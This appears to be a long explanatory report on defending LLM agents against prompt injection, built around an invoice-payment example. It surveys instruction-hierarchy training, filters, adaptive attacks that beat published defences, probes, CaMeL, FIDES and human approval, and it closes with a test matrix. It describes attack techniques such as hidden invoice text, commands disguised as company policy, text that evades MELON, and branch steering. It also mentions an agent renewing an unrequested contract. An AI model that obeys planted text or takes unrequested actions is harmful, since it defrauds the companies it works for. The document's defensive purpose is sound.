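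The test used a crude attack, a demand for a keyword, and only models from 2023 or earlier. Google's experience also raises doubts about why the method works. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google inserted markers into emails every eight characters and found that they worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text. If so, the method works more by garbling the attack than by showing the model where the text came from, and an attacker can look for wording that survives the markers.

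### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can also train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the operator's instructions first, then the user's, then any in a tool result.

For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, attributed the parts to different sources, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. To cover web pages, they had a second model insert commands into search results and rewarded it for confusing the first model.

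The trained model also resisted jailbreaks better, although the training included none, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of known attacks. But it sometimes refused harmless requests. The training also taught it to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result, which is too strict for much office work. For example, an invoice may contain a legitimate instruction to quote a reference number when paying.

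A later OpenAI study, by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, states a more flexible rule. The ranking has four levels: system (the model's provider), developer (the company building the application), user and tool. Let B be the set of responses that the higher levels allow, and C the set that satisfies the next level down. The new set of allowed responses is

B ∩ C if any response belongs to both sets, and otherwise B

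The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can also follow every higher-ranked one. Applied literally, this rule would not stop the invoice attack, because a planted request to update the supplier's bank details doesn't conflict with "process this invoice". The operator would have to forbid such changes explicitly.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The tasks were deliberately easy, such as answering without revealing a PIN, so a failure usually meant that the model had followed a conflicting message. A short program graded each response. During training, an attacking model wrote the conflicting messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised them, so the attacks became harder to resist as the model improved.

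Afterwards, 127 paid testers attacked the model and earned bonuses for success. They could revise their attacks after each reply.

| System | Tasks in which the tester succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini after training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with the same model also checking each response | 7.1% | 0.2% |

This is good evidence that training helps, especially since testers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and only 33 against the original. But their attacks covered the types of task used in training, not an agent with email and payment tools.

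The results on prompt injection are mixed. On OpenAI's internal test of agents, the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%. Both tests used attacks prepared in advance. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished GPT-5 Mini, the attacker's success rate on the training tasks started low and kept climbing. Having GPT-5 Mini check its own responses slowed the climb.

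The training reduced the model's abilities only slightly. Scores on difficult science questions did not change, but the share of its chat answers preferred over those of o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

Ranking instructions by source also depends on the surrounding software to label each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once software gives text a high-ranking label, the training makes the model more likely to obey it. If a program copies part of an email into the operator's instructions, the training would therefore make the model more likely to obey any instructions an attacker planted in that part. Attackers can also forge the labels inside a tool result, and Ye and colleagues showed that merely imitating a user's writing style can have a similar effect.

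Researchers are still refining how they train models to prioritise instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five priority levels and penalises serious violations more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates training examples from pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a program for each instruction to produce the right and wrong answers.

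Two other methods train models to separate instructions from data. *StruQ* (2024) puts instructions and data in separate inputs and trains the model to follow only those in the instruction input. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that ignores a planted command. Its developers reported that attacks on one version, Meta SecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work described in the previous section.

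### Classifiers that screen inputs

A classifier is a separate model that checks text and blocks anything it labels an attack. A company can add one without changing its main model. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks.

This approach assumes that new attacks will resemble old ones. PromptGuard missed most of the hidden text in the CrackedPDFs benchmark and in real résumés, partly because it didn't receive the signs of hiding that a detector can find in a PDF's structure. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

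### What happened when attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. The adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of the 12.

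Their attacks repeated a cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the most promising versions. In the automated search on AgentDojo, one language model wrote the planted text and another scored each attempt from 1 to 10, with up to 800 attempts in each scenario. For some other defences, the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

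The table shows results for seven defences on AgentDojo. The standard attack, a fixed text supplied with the benchmark, never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
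| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor, Google's filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The successful texts exploited the assumptions behind each defence. Repeating the user's request is meant to keep the model on its task, so the search produced texts that presented the attacker's goal as a step the task required. To pass the filters, it produced texts that read like routine company policy.

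MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the commands probably came from the tool results rather than the user. The search found planted instructions that told the model to ignore them if it was only summarising. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks designed with knowledge of how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 76% without that knowledge.

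Another defence, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document. If the model doesn't repeat the word, Data Sentinel treats the document as an attack. The trained attacker got past this check every time and made the model perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy.

The two training methods also failed. Imitating the operator's instructions worked against StruQ in every case tested. Against Meta SecAlign, the standard attack succeeded 5% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. The training did slow the attacker down. The search typically needed 37 attempts to find a working text, compared with 14 for Llama 3.3 70B, the model Meta SecAlign was made from. The remaining two defences concern jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks beat RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100%.

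The filters offer a poor trade-off between security and usefulness. PIGuard stopped the standard attack completely but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. PromptGuard hardly affected Gemini's work or the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

These rates show what a well-informed attacker with many attempts can achieve. The search had access to the agent's output and, for the filters, the confidence score behind each decision. Someone emailing an invoice usually can't see either. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, not what resources an attacker would need.

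They also conclude that prompting defences such as spotlighting make models no more resistant to attack, but their own figures don't fully support this. On GPT-5 Mini, the search's success rate was 75% without spotlighting and 47% with it, though the difference could be chance, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied widely between runs. In the human competition, spotlighting seemed to help Grok 4, where the attack success rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7%, but the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Each comparison used a single task.

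More than one team has reached the main finding. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Human attackers were more effective than Nasr and colleagues' automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

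### Filtering images and training on altered ones

An image filter has to deal with both written commands and perturbations, and a method that stops one may do nothing about the other.

Software can look for written commands in an image by extracting the text with OCR and passing it to a classifier. This works only if the OCR reads the text as well as the model does. In DeepKeep's tests, the OCR read slanted lettering less well than the model did. Even when the OCR works, an attacker can word the command to get past the classifier. The method also misses perturbations, because they contain no text.

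Re-encoding an image, usually by saving it again as a JPEG, discards fine detail and can weaken a perturbation. But most attacks survived recompression in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Stronger filtering worked better, but it can blur faint stamps and small print that the model needs to read. An attacker who knows which filter a company uses can include it when computing the perturbation, so that the changes survive.

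Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. If F is a model with parameters θ, x an image, y the correct answer and L a measure of error, the developer looks for the parameters that

minimise the average of max L( F(x + δ; θ), y ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

For each training image, software finds the perturbation δ within the limit ε that causes the largest error, then adjusts the parameters so that the model answers correctly despite the change. Nasr and colleagues note that, in earlier research on image models, training gave meaningful protection only if it computed new attacks throughout, and only against the kinds of perturbation it used. Training on a fixed set of altered images failed against new attacks, as StruQ and Meta SecAlign did with text.

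Image classifiers trained this way usually become less accurate on unaltered images. The developer of a model that reads invoices or scans would have to weigh extra mistakes on genuine documents against protection from a rare attack. The training also takes much more computation, because the software must search for a new perturbation at each step. A company using a closed model has to rely on the developer to do this training.

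### Do activation probes detect attacks?

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If these numbers differ when the context contains a planted command, a probe could detect the command and stop the agent before it acts. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

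In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested a probe on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the model worked through 80 recorded web tasks. They planted commands in a banner on the screenshot, in a tool result, or in the page's accessibility text, which describes the page for software such as screen readers. The probe reached an AUC of 0.998 on the banners.

To find out what the probe had detected, the researchers replaced the malicious banner with others of the same size, colour and position, and scored them with the same probe.

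| Content of the banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious command | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated gibberish from clean pages as well as it separated commands from clean pages, but it could not tell gibberish from commands. It seems to have mostly detected a banner with writing on it, so an agent that used this probe might stop at every cookie notice.

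The results for planted text were weaker still. The probe scored 0.705 on accessibility text and 0.771 on tool results. A classifier that used only four numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, scored a perfect 1. Planted text always made the input longer, so a classifier could solve the test from length alone.

The probe scored the malicious banner higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, which suggests it was somewhat sensitive to meaning. But the researchers used only five harmless instructions, and the gibberish kept some visual features of the attacks, such as their punctuation. They tested one small model on 20 tasks, added the banner comparisons after seeing the high score, and did not try attacks designed to fool the probe. Their results are a good reason to demand such comparisons from anyone selling a probe, but a better probe may still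 be possible.

### Can the problem be trained away?

The best argument for training is that attack success rates differ so much between models of the same general kind. The standard AgentDojo attack succeeded in 30% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and never against GPT-5 Mini. Gray Swan found similar gaps, and lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 than for Claude Opus 4.8. None of these models has a built-in boundary between instructions and data, so the lack of one doesn't by itself determine how often a model fails. Guo and colleagues give more direct evidence, because they compared the same model before and after training.

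David C argues that marking, training and detection all try to impose a distinction that language models don't inherently make. He accepts that these methods can make attacks harder, but warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. His argument is a strong reason to doubt any guarantee, but it doesn't show how small the remaining risk could become.

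Developers' recent statements fit both positions. Guo and colleagues call their training a viable way to improve resistance on frontier models, and they propose training attackers and defenders together with more computing power. OpenAI claims only that GPT-6 Astra resists planted instructions better than its predecessor. Anthropic publishes falling attack success rates but still warns customers against using Claude in Excel with untrusted files.

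The practical disagreement is therefore about whether training can make failures rare enough for a company to rely on the model without other controls. Attackers trained against new models could provide the most useful evidence. The case for training would be stronger if their success levelled off near zero as they used more computing power, outside teams found the same across web pages, images and tool descriptions, and the models remained useful for ordinary work. If success kept climbing, as it did against the trained GPT-5 Mini, David C's position would look stronger.

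Even a very good test result would not prove that a defence is secure, because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, it would show only that the tested attacks failed. The result also would not cover false content, which contains no instruction that the model could rank or refuse.

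## Can a system be designed so that a fooled model does little harm?

Engineers can't count on a model to ignore planted commands, so they also limit what a fooled model can do. The best of these designs stop a planted command from making an agent take any extra action. They offer much less protection against false information in a field the agent would have used anyway.

### Limiting the agent's permissions

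Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An agent that answers questions about unpaid invoices needs to read the supplier register but doesn't need to change it. If the company gives it only a tool for reading, a planted request to edit bank details fails even if it fools the model.

A system can limit the harm from a fooled model in this way only if it has separate tools for reading and writing. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends assessing each action a service offers instead of approving the whole service, because searching records carries different risks from changing them. The guide also warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write.

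An agent with the right tools for its task can still use them to do something it shouldn't. In one of the guide's examples, an invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep work going. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. OpenAI recommends granting temporary permissions for each task and requiring independent approval for anything outside that task. It also advises enforcing each limit close to where the action takes effect, so that the payment system itself enforces a maximum amount.

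A company can make data theft harder by letting an agent contact only a short list of approved addresses and by stopping its answers from loading external images. The EchoLeak attack got past such a list through an approved Microsoft service, so a company also has to check what each approved service can forward.

Least privilege, which means giving each agent only the tools its role needs, limits the damage from an attack more than it prevents the attack. When Paul and Nandy applied it to their six agents, no agent could call a tool outside its role, but attacks through tool results and descriptions still succeeded in 34% of attempts, down from 43%. An agent that needs a payment tool for its job can still misuse it.

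Paul and Nandy also had the agents sign their messages cryptographically, which cut the success rate of attacks through those messages from 31% to 2.8%. This result may not hold for other attacks, because a signature only proves which agent sent a message. An agent that has already followed a planted command can still produce a valid signature.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a simple limit to each session, meaning the work an agent does before it starts again with an empty context. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

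- it processes untrusted content (A)
- it can access sensitive systems or private data (B)
- it can change something or communicate externally (C)

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule draws on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C also covers payments and edits to records, so the rule applies to the invoice agent, which has all three properties. The company could remove any one of them, but each removal would have a drawback.

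| Property removed | Change to the invoice agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads invoices only from trusted senders | A criminal using a real supplier's email account still gets through |
| B | It works on test data, without access to real records | It can't process real payments |
| C | It prepares payments, and a clerk approves them | Work is slower and depends on the clerk's attention |

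Meta says an agent can sometimes change configuration during a session. For example, it could research a question on the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before opening internal systems. It should also lose the ability to change important records, because any planted text from the web is still in its context.

Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of attacks deterministically, but its article presents worked examples and no tests. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious outcomes. That ranking doesn't suit every job, because a company loses as much when a clerk pays a criminal because of an agent's false summary as when the agent makes the payment itself.

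### Planning before reading

An agent can also decide what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

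| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted content | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
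| Dual model | A planner has tools but never reads untrusted text, while a reader has no tools | Corrupt what the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through retrieved data |

The map-reduce design suits a request to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. One model checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, as they could with a real invoice, but the file can't make the agent search for other files.

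In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-model design, in which one model (the planner) directs tools and another (the reader) processes untrusted content. For example, the planner might have the reader find an email address in a letter. Ordinary software stores the answer as a variable, and the planner can tell a tool to use that variable without receiving its contents. The software inserts the address only when it runs the tool. Any command in the letter therefore reaches a model that can't act on it.

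In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues develop this idea into the code-then-execute design with a system called CaMeL. A planner turns the user's request into a complete program before anything reads untrusted content. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls a quarantined reader when the program needs information from a document. The interpreter also labels the data and can check those labels against security rules before calling a tool.

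The separation guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning planted text can't add steps or change the conditions under which they run. The guarantee comes from the structure of the system, so it holds even when the attacker knows the design and has completely fooled the model that reads the text. The guarantee doesn't cover the values that pass through the program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that is only allowed to search for files and move them. Planted text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

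A fixed program suits some tasks better than others. In the simulated offices and banks of AgentDojo, CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines and about five tool calls. But if a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the planner can't know the steps without reading the email.

### A marked region is a weaker separation

Some systems keep instructions and data in the same context and separate them only with markers. The résumé screener in *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) puts the applicant's text between markers and tells the model never to follow instructions found there. Before adding the markers, it removes text that a browser wouldn't display, deletes invisible characters and redacts phrases that look like commands. In a test with 72 manipulated résumés, 16.7% of attacks still worked when the screener used only the three cleaning steps, and none worked when it used only the markers.

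That perfect score is almost no evidence of how real models would behave, because Barach used a simulated screener, a program written to obey commands outside the markers and ignore those inside. Barach acknowledges this and expects the markers to work only partly on a real model, as they did in Microsoft's spotlighting experiments. By contrast, CaMeL's planner never receives the document, so it can't treat the document's text as an instruction.

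The detection results depend less on the simulation. ResumeShield flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés and none of the 32 clean ones. The four it missed contained reworded commands in visible text, where a recruiter could notice them. An applicant can therefore evade the search for hidden text only by risking discovery. However, Barach generated all the résumés, and the software doesn't yet handle PDF or Word files, which offer more places to hide text. It also can't detect a false qualification written in ordinary visible text.

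### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as a program combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it in FIDES, an agent system developed at Microsoft. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

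Suppose Ana and Ben may read a salary file, and Ben and Carla may read an email. If an agent summarises both, the system calculates the permitted readers of the summary as

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

so the agent may not send the summary to Ana or Carla. Integrity works in the opposite direction, because one untrusted source is enough to make the whole result untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might allow a payment only if the decision to pay came from trusted data.

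An agent that reads one untrusted email would lose permission to do much else, because everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables, as in the dual-model design. It can also use a quarantined reader to get a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence, too little to carry a command, so a company may choose to let the agent act on the answer.

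Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model now several generations old. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an agent without label checks. Against FIDES with label checks, the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers examined them and judged that none was a real violation.

The table shows the cost in ordinary tasks completed, when nobody was attacking.

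| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Part of this gap came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the rules blocked payments based on untrusted files. A better model can't remove that conflict, because the blocked task and the attack both consist of paying whoever a document names.

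Costa and colleagues used a fixed set of planted texts. This matters less than it would in a test of filters, because FIDES checks labels, not wording. A bigger weakness is how they assigned the labels. They marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a real company would have to identify the dangerous fields itself. They also assumed that tool descriptions were safe, so their result doesn't cover tool poisoning.

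### The invoice in a protected system

Suppose the accounts-payable clerk's company replaces its invoice agent with a system like CaMeL. The clerk asks it to process the criminal's invoice, and the planner writes this program before anything opens the file:

1. Have the reader extract the supplier's name, the amount and the account number.
2. Look up the supplier in the register.
3. Schedule a payment of that amount to that account number.
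4. Email a confirmation to the supplier's address in the register.

The hidden text is a request for the agent to update the supplier's bank details. The reader receives it but has no tools, and no step in the program edits the register, so the request has no effect. A command to email the supplier list to a stranger would fail for the same reason.

The false account number still gets through. The hidden notice about a change of bank can lead the reader to return the criminal's number in step 1, and the interpreter then pays that account in step 3. The program runs exactly as planned, because the number is in the right format and nothing about it shows who owns the account.

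The company can prevent this with a different third step. If a is the account number on the invoice and r is the one in the register, the program should

pay r if a = r, and otherwise stop and ask the clerk

Planted text can then cause a delay, but it can't determine where the money goes. Some versions of the attack would still work, depending on what the program compares.

| False content | Check in the program | Result |
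|---|---|---|
| A new account number | None | The company pays the criminal |
| A new account number | Comparison with the register | The program stops |
| A new account number that the criminal has already added to the register | Comparison with the register | The company pays the criminal |
| An inflated amount | Comparison of account numbers only | The company pays too much |
| An inflated amount | Comparison with the purchase order | The program stops |

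Comparing two records helps only if the attacker can't write to both. A register that accepts suppliers' own updates isn't independent of them, so someone should confirm each change by calling a phone number the company already had.

A strict label rule could also block every payment to an account number taken from an invoice. That would stop this fraud, but it would also delay the first payment to any new supplier until someone had confirmed the account. False-content attacks can still work against a protected design because businesses rely on outsiders for some facts, and restricting how an agent uses a fact does not verify that it is true.

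### Agents that must look at the screen

Separating the planner from the model that reads the content works much the same for a scanned invoice as for text. A perturbation of the image or a command in a stamp can fool the model that reads the invoice, but that model still has no tools. Agents that work from screenshots are harder to protect, because a planner can't determine in advance where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it.

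*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of CaMeL whose planner writes one long program in advance, with a branch for each situation it predicts. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, and a second check compares the description with a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible". The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and on any run the interpreter did not reach about half of the steps.

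The researchers tested the protected agent on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. An unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed all 109. The protected version completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The higher figure is relevant only if something can recognise the successful attempt. A failed attempt may also have changed files or sent an email, so the single-attempt figure is a better guide to how useful the agent would be at work. That figure slightly overstates the loss in performance, because an unprotected agent would probably also fail some of these tasks if it tried them again.

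The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 19% for smaller open models. For UI-TARS, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 29.0%, but this compares one attempt without protection with the best of three attempts with it. With a single protected attempt, the rate was about 22%, even though the protected version used a much stronger model as its planner. That is still a small loss for a system that planted commands can't redirect. The protected design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

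Attackers can still influence which branch the program follows, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many programs include a step to find a cookie notice and click on it. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can make the reader return the advertisement's position, and the planned click then takes the agent to the attacker's site.

Two additional checks failed to stop branch steering reliably. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught simple advertisements but missed more complex ones that were also disguised in the code. Having a second model verify the target did not work against an advertisement with a perturbation, because the perturbation made the reader give a position and an explanation that both looked legitimate. In these attacks, the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. That is realistic for a cookie notice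 but would be much harder for a payment that depends on several correct readings of the screen.

Labels help less when a model clicks on a screen than when it calls ordinary tools. A rule can restrict a tool called "send payment" because its effect is clear, but a click at a given position might close a window or transfer money, depending on what is there.

### Requiring evidence before an action

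*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) addresses how a model can act wrongly because it has a false belief about what is on a page, whether an attacker deceived it or it misread the page on its own. In the paper's design, the model can propose an action, but its own statements don't count as evidence that the action is safe.

Each type of action has a list of facts that must be true before the system can take it. Before a click, for instance, the button must exist at the stated position, match the task and come from a safe source. Separate software checks these facts using the page's code, OCR and the accessibility text. Each successful check produces a certificate that records the fact, its source and the software's confidence. A fixed program then allows the action, requests more evidence or blocks it.

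The design can still fail in three ways. If s is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, b the chance that an action bypasses the gate, and eᵢ the chance that a checker wrongly confirms false fact i, then

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ s + b + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If the list has a 2% chance of being incomplete, there is no bypass, and each of two false facts has a 1% chance of passing, the limit is 4%. The formula is mainly useful for identifying which rates a company should measure, though it doesn't lower any of them.

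In a test with 200 tasks, the system completed all 60 harmless ones and allowed none of the 140 unsafe actions. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.7%. Half of the unsafe tasks involved planted commands and half involved false beliefs. When the researchers let the system consult only one source of evidence, 40% of the false-belief attacks succeeded, which is a good reason to compare the page's code with what appears on screen.

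Ordinary safety instructions did much worse in a larger test on recorded tasks. They let through 51% of the unsafe actions caused by planted commands and 86% of those caused by false beliefs.

The perfect result depends on checkers that the researchers strengthened after attacking them. Before they made four fixes, 15% of their attacks passed the gate. In a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks on file structure and metadata got past the parser. Someone must also write the list of facts for every tool. When GPT-5.4 drafted lists for 12 new tools, it found 46% of the facts that experts considered necessary. The researchers reached 100% only after further attacks and an expert's review.

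For the invoice, a certificate could show that an account number visibly appears in the payment box. This would catch a false number that exists only in hidden text. But if the criminal prints the false number in the box, OCR will correctly find it there, so the company still needs a separate record of who owns the account.

### What can a human approver catch?

Most of these designs eventually rely on a person to approve the riskiest actions. That person needs information beyond the agent's own account of its work. In the Claude for Excel demonstration, for example, the approval request didn't show the harmful formula. An agent fooled by a planted notice that a supplier has changed banks will likewise describe the payment as routine, because the notice has shaped both the payment and the explanation.

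Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the tool call itself and from records the agent can't edit. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For the invoice, the clerk should see the full account number, the number used for the last payment, and when and how the register changed, not just "Pay the supplier €8,400". If the clerk checks the account number only against the invoice, the two will match and the fraud will succeed.

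Some effects of an agent's actions are hard to see even on a good screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent could hide private data in an email with invisible characters, so even a careful reader might approve the message. Software can remove these characters before the email is sent. They also note that many people can't judge the computer commands an agent proposes, and that reviewing an action by voice is harder than on a screen. Foerster and colleagues suggest letting users inspect a plan before it runs, but few clerks could usefully review a plan with 213 lines of code.

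Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI notes that an agent may already have read confidential records when a person refuses to let it send a message, and those records could still be leaked by another permitted route.

The more often a system asks people to approve actions, the less attention each request is likely to get. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta warns that users may confirm warnings without reading them. The danger is plausible, but none of the three measured how often approvers miss an attack or how quickly their attention declines, so a company can't assume that an approval step catches any particular share of attacks.

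A system can at least reserve approvals for cases where human review can help. Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices a month and ten of them show changed bank details. A clerk who has to approve every payment will see those ten mixed in with 990 routine requests. If software automatically pays the invoices whose bank details match its records and stops the other ten, the clerk has time to telephone each of those suppliers.

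## What should an organisation test and document before relying on such a system?

An organisation should test the system it will use, with its own parser, tools and permissions, because a model's published scores come from other set-ups. The aim is assurance, meaning evidence and argument that the system is secure enough for a stated use. That use should be specific, such as paying existing suppliers up to €10,000 per invoice, because a company can't test whether an agent is secure in general.

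An organisation should first list the channels through which content reaches the agent and who can write to each. It should then work out the worst actions the agent's permissions allow, and test each channel with each of those actions against limits set in advance. Once the agent is in use, the organisation should monitor it and repeat the tests whenever the model, the parser or a tool changes.

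### Finding the channels

The first section listed the invoice agent's channels, but a company should check any such list against what its model receives. It can adapt Li's test of Office parsers by putting marker words throughout a file and searching the agent's complete context for them. Any marker that appears there reached the model through an open channel. If a marker visible on the page is missing, the model is working from an incomplete document.

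The same check works for supplier records. Tool descriptions are easier, since staff can read them directly in the context.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. This is a useful start, but an inventory might list the supplier register only as a database. For security testing, the company also needs to record that suppliers can enter any text in the register's company-name field.

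Some channels will prove unnecessary. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from functions a system doesn't use, as when a system takes only one kind of input but runs on a multimodal model. An agent that answers questions about typed contracts may not need image input. The invoice agent needs it because some suppliers send scans.

### The worst permitted action

For each tool, the company should write down the most harmful call that the agent's permissions allow, regardless of its instructions. The invoice agent could replace a supplier's account number, pay too much, or email the supplier list to a stranger. Replacing the account number is worse than a single wrong payment because it also diverts later payments.

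Staff should send each forbidden call straight to the payment system or the register, without involving the model, and confirm that the system rejects it. Reading the settings page isn't enough to establish what the agent can do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for AI.)

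Removing permissions also reduces the testing needed. Eight channels and four harmful actions make 32 pairs, or 9,600 runs at 300 tests per pair. If the company stops the agent from emailing anyone outside the register, it removes most of the risk from one of the four actions and much of the need to test it. The company can't test a single channel and assume the others are similar, because a model that resists commands in one may follow them in another, as Sakib and colleagues found.

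### A test matrix for the invoice agent

The matrix below covers four channels, with planted commands and false content in separate rows because they need different tests.

| Channel | Type of attack | What the tester changes | Action at risk | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the parser | Planted command | Hidden text asks for new bank details in the register | Editing the register | No edit in 300 tests |
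| Text from the parser | False content | Hidden text gives a different account number | Paying the wrong account | Payment software refuses every time |
| Page image | Planted command | Faint lettering in the stamp asks for the supplier list | Emailing private data | No such email in 300 tests |
| Page image | False content | The printed account number differs from the register | Paying the wrong account | Payment software refuses every time |
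| Line-item table | Planted command | A cell asks the agent to skip the purchase-order check | Overpaying | The check runs every time |
| Line-item table | False content | The quantity differs from the purchase order | Overpaying | Payment software refuses every time |
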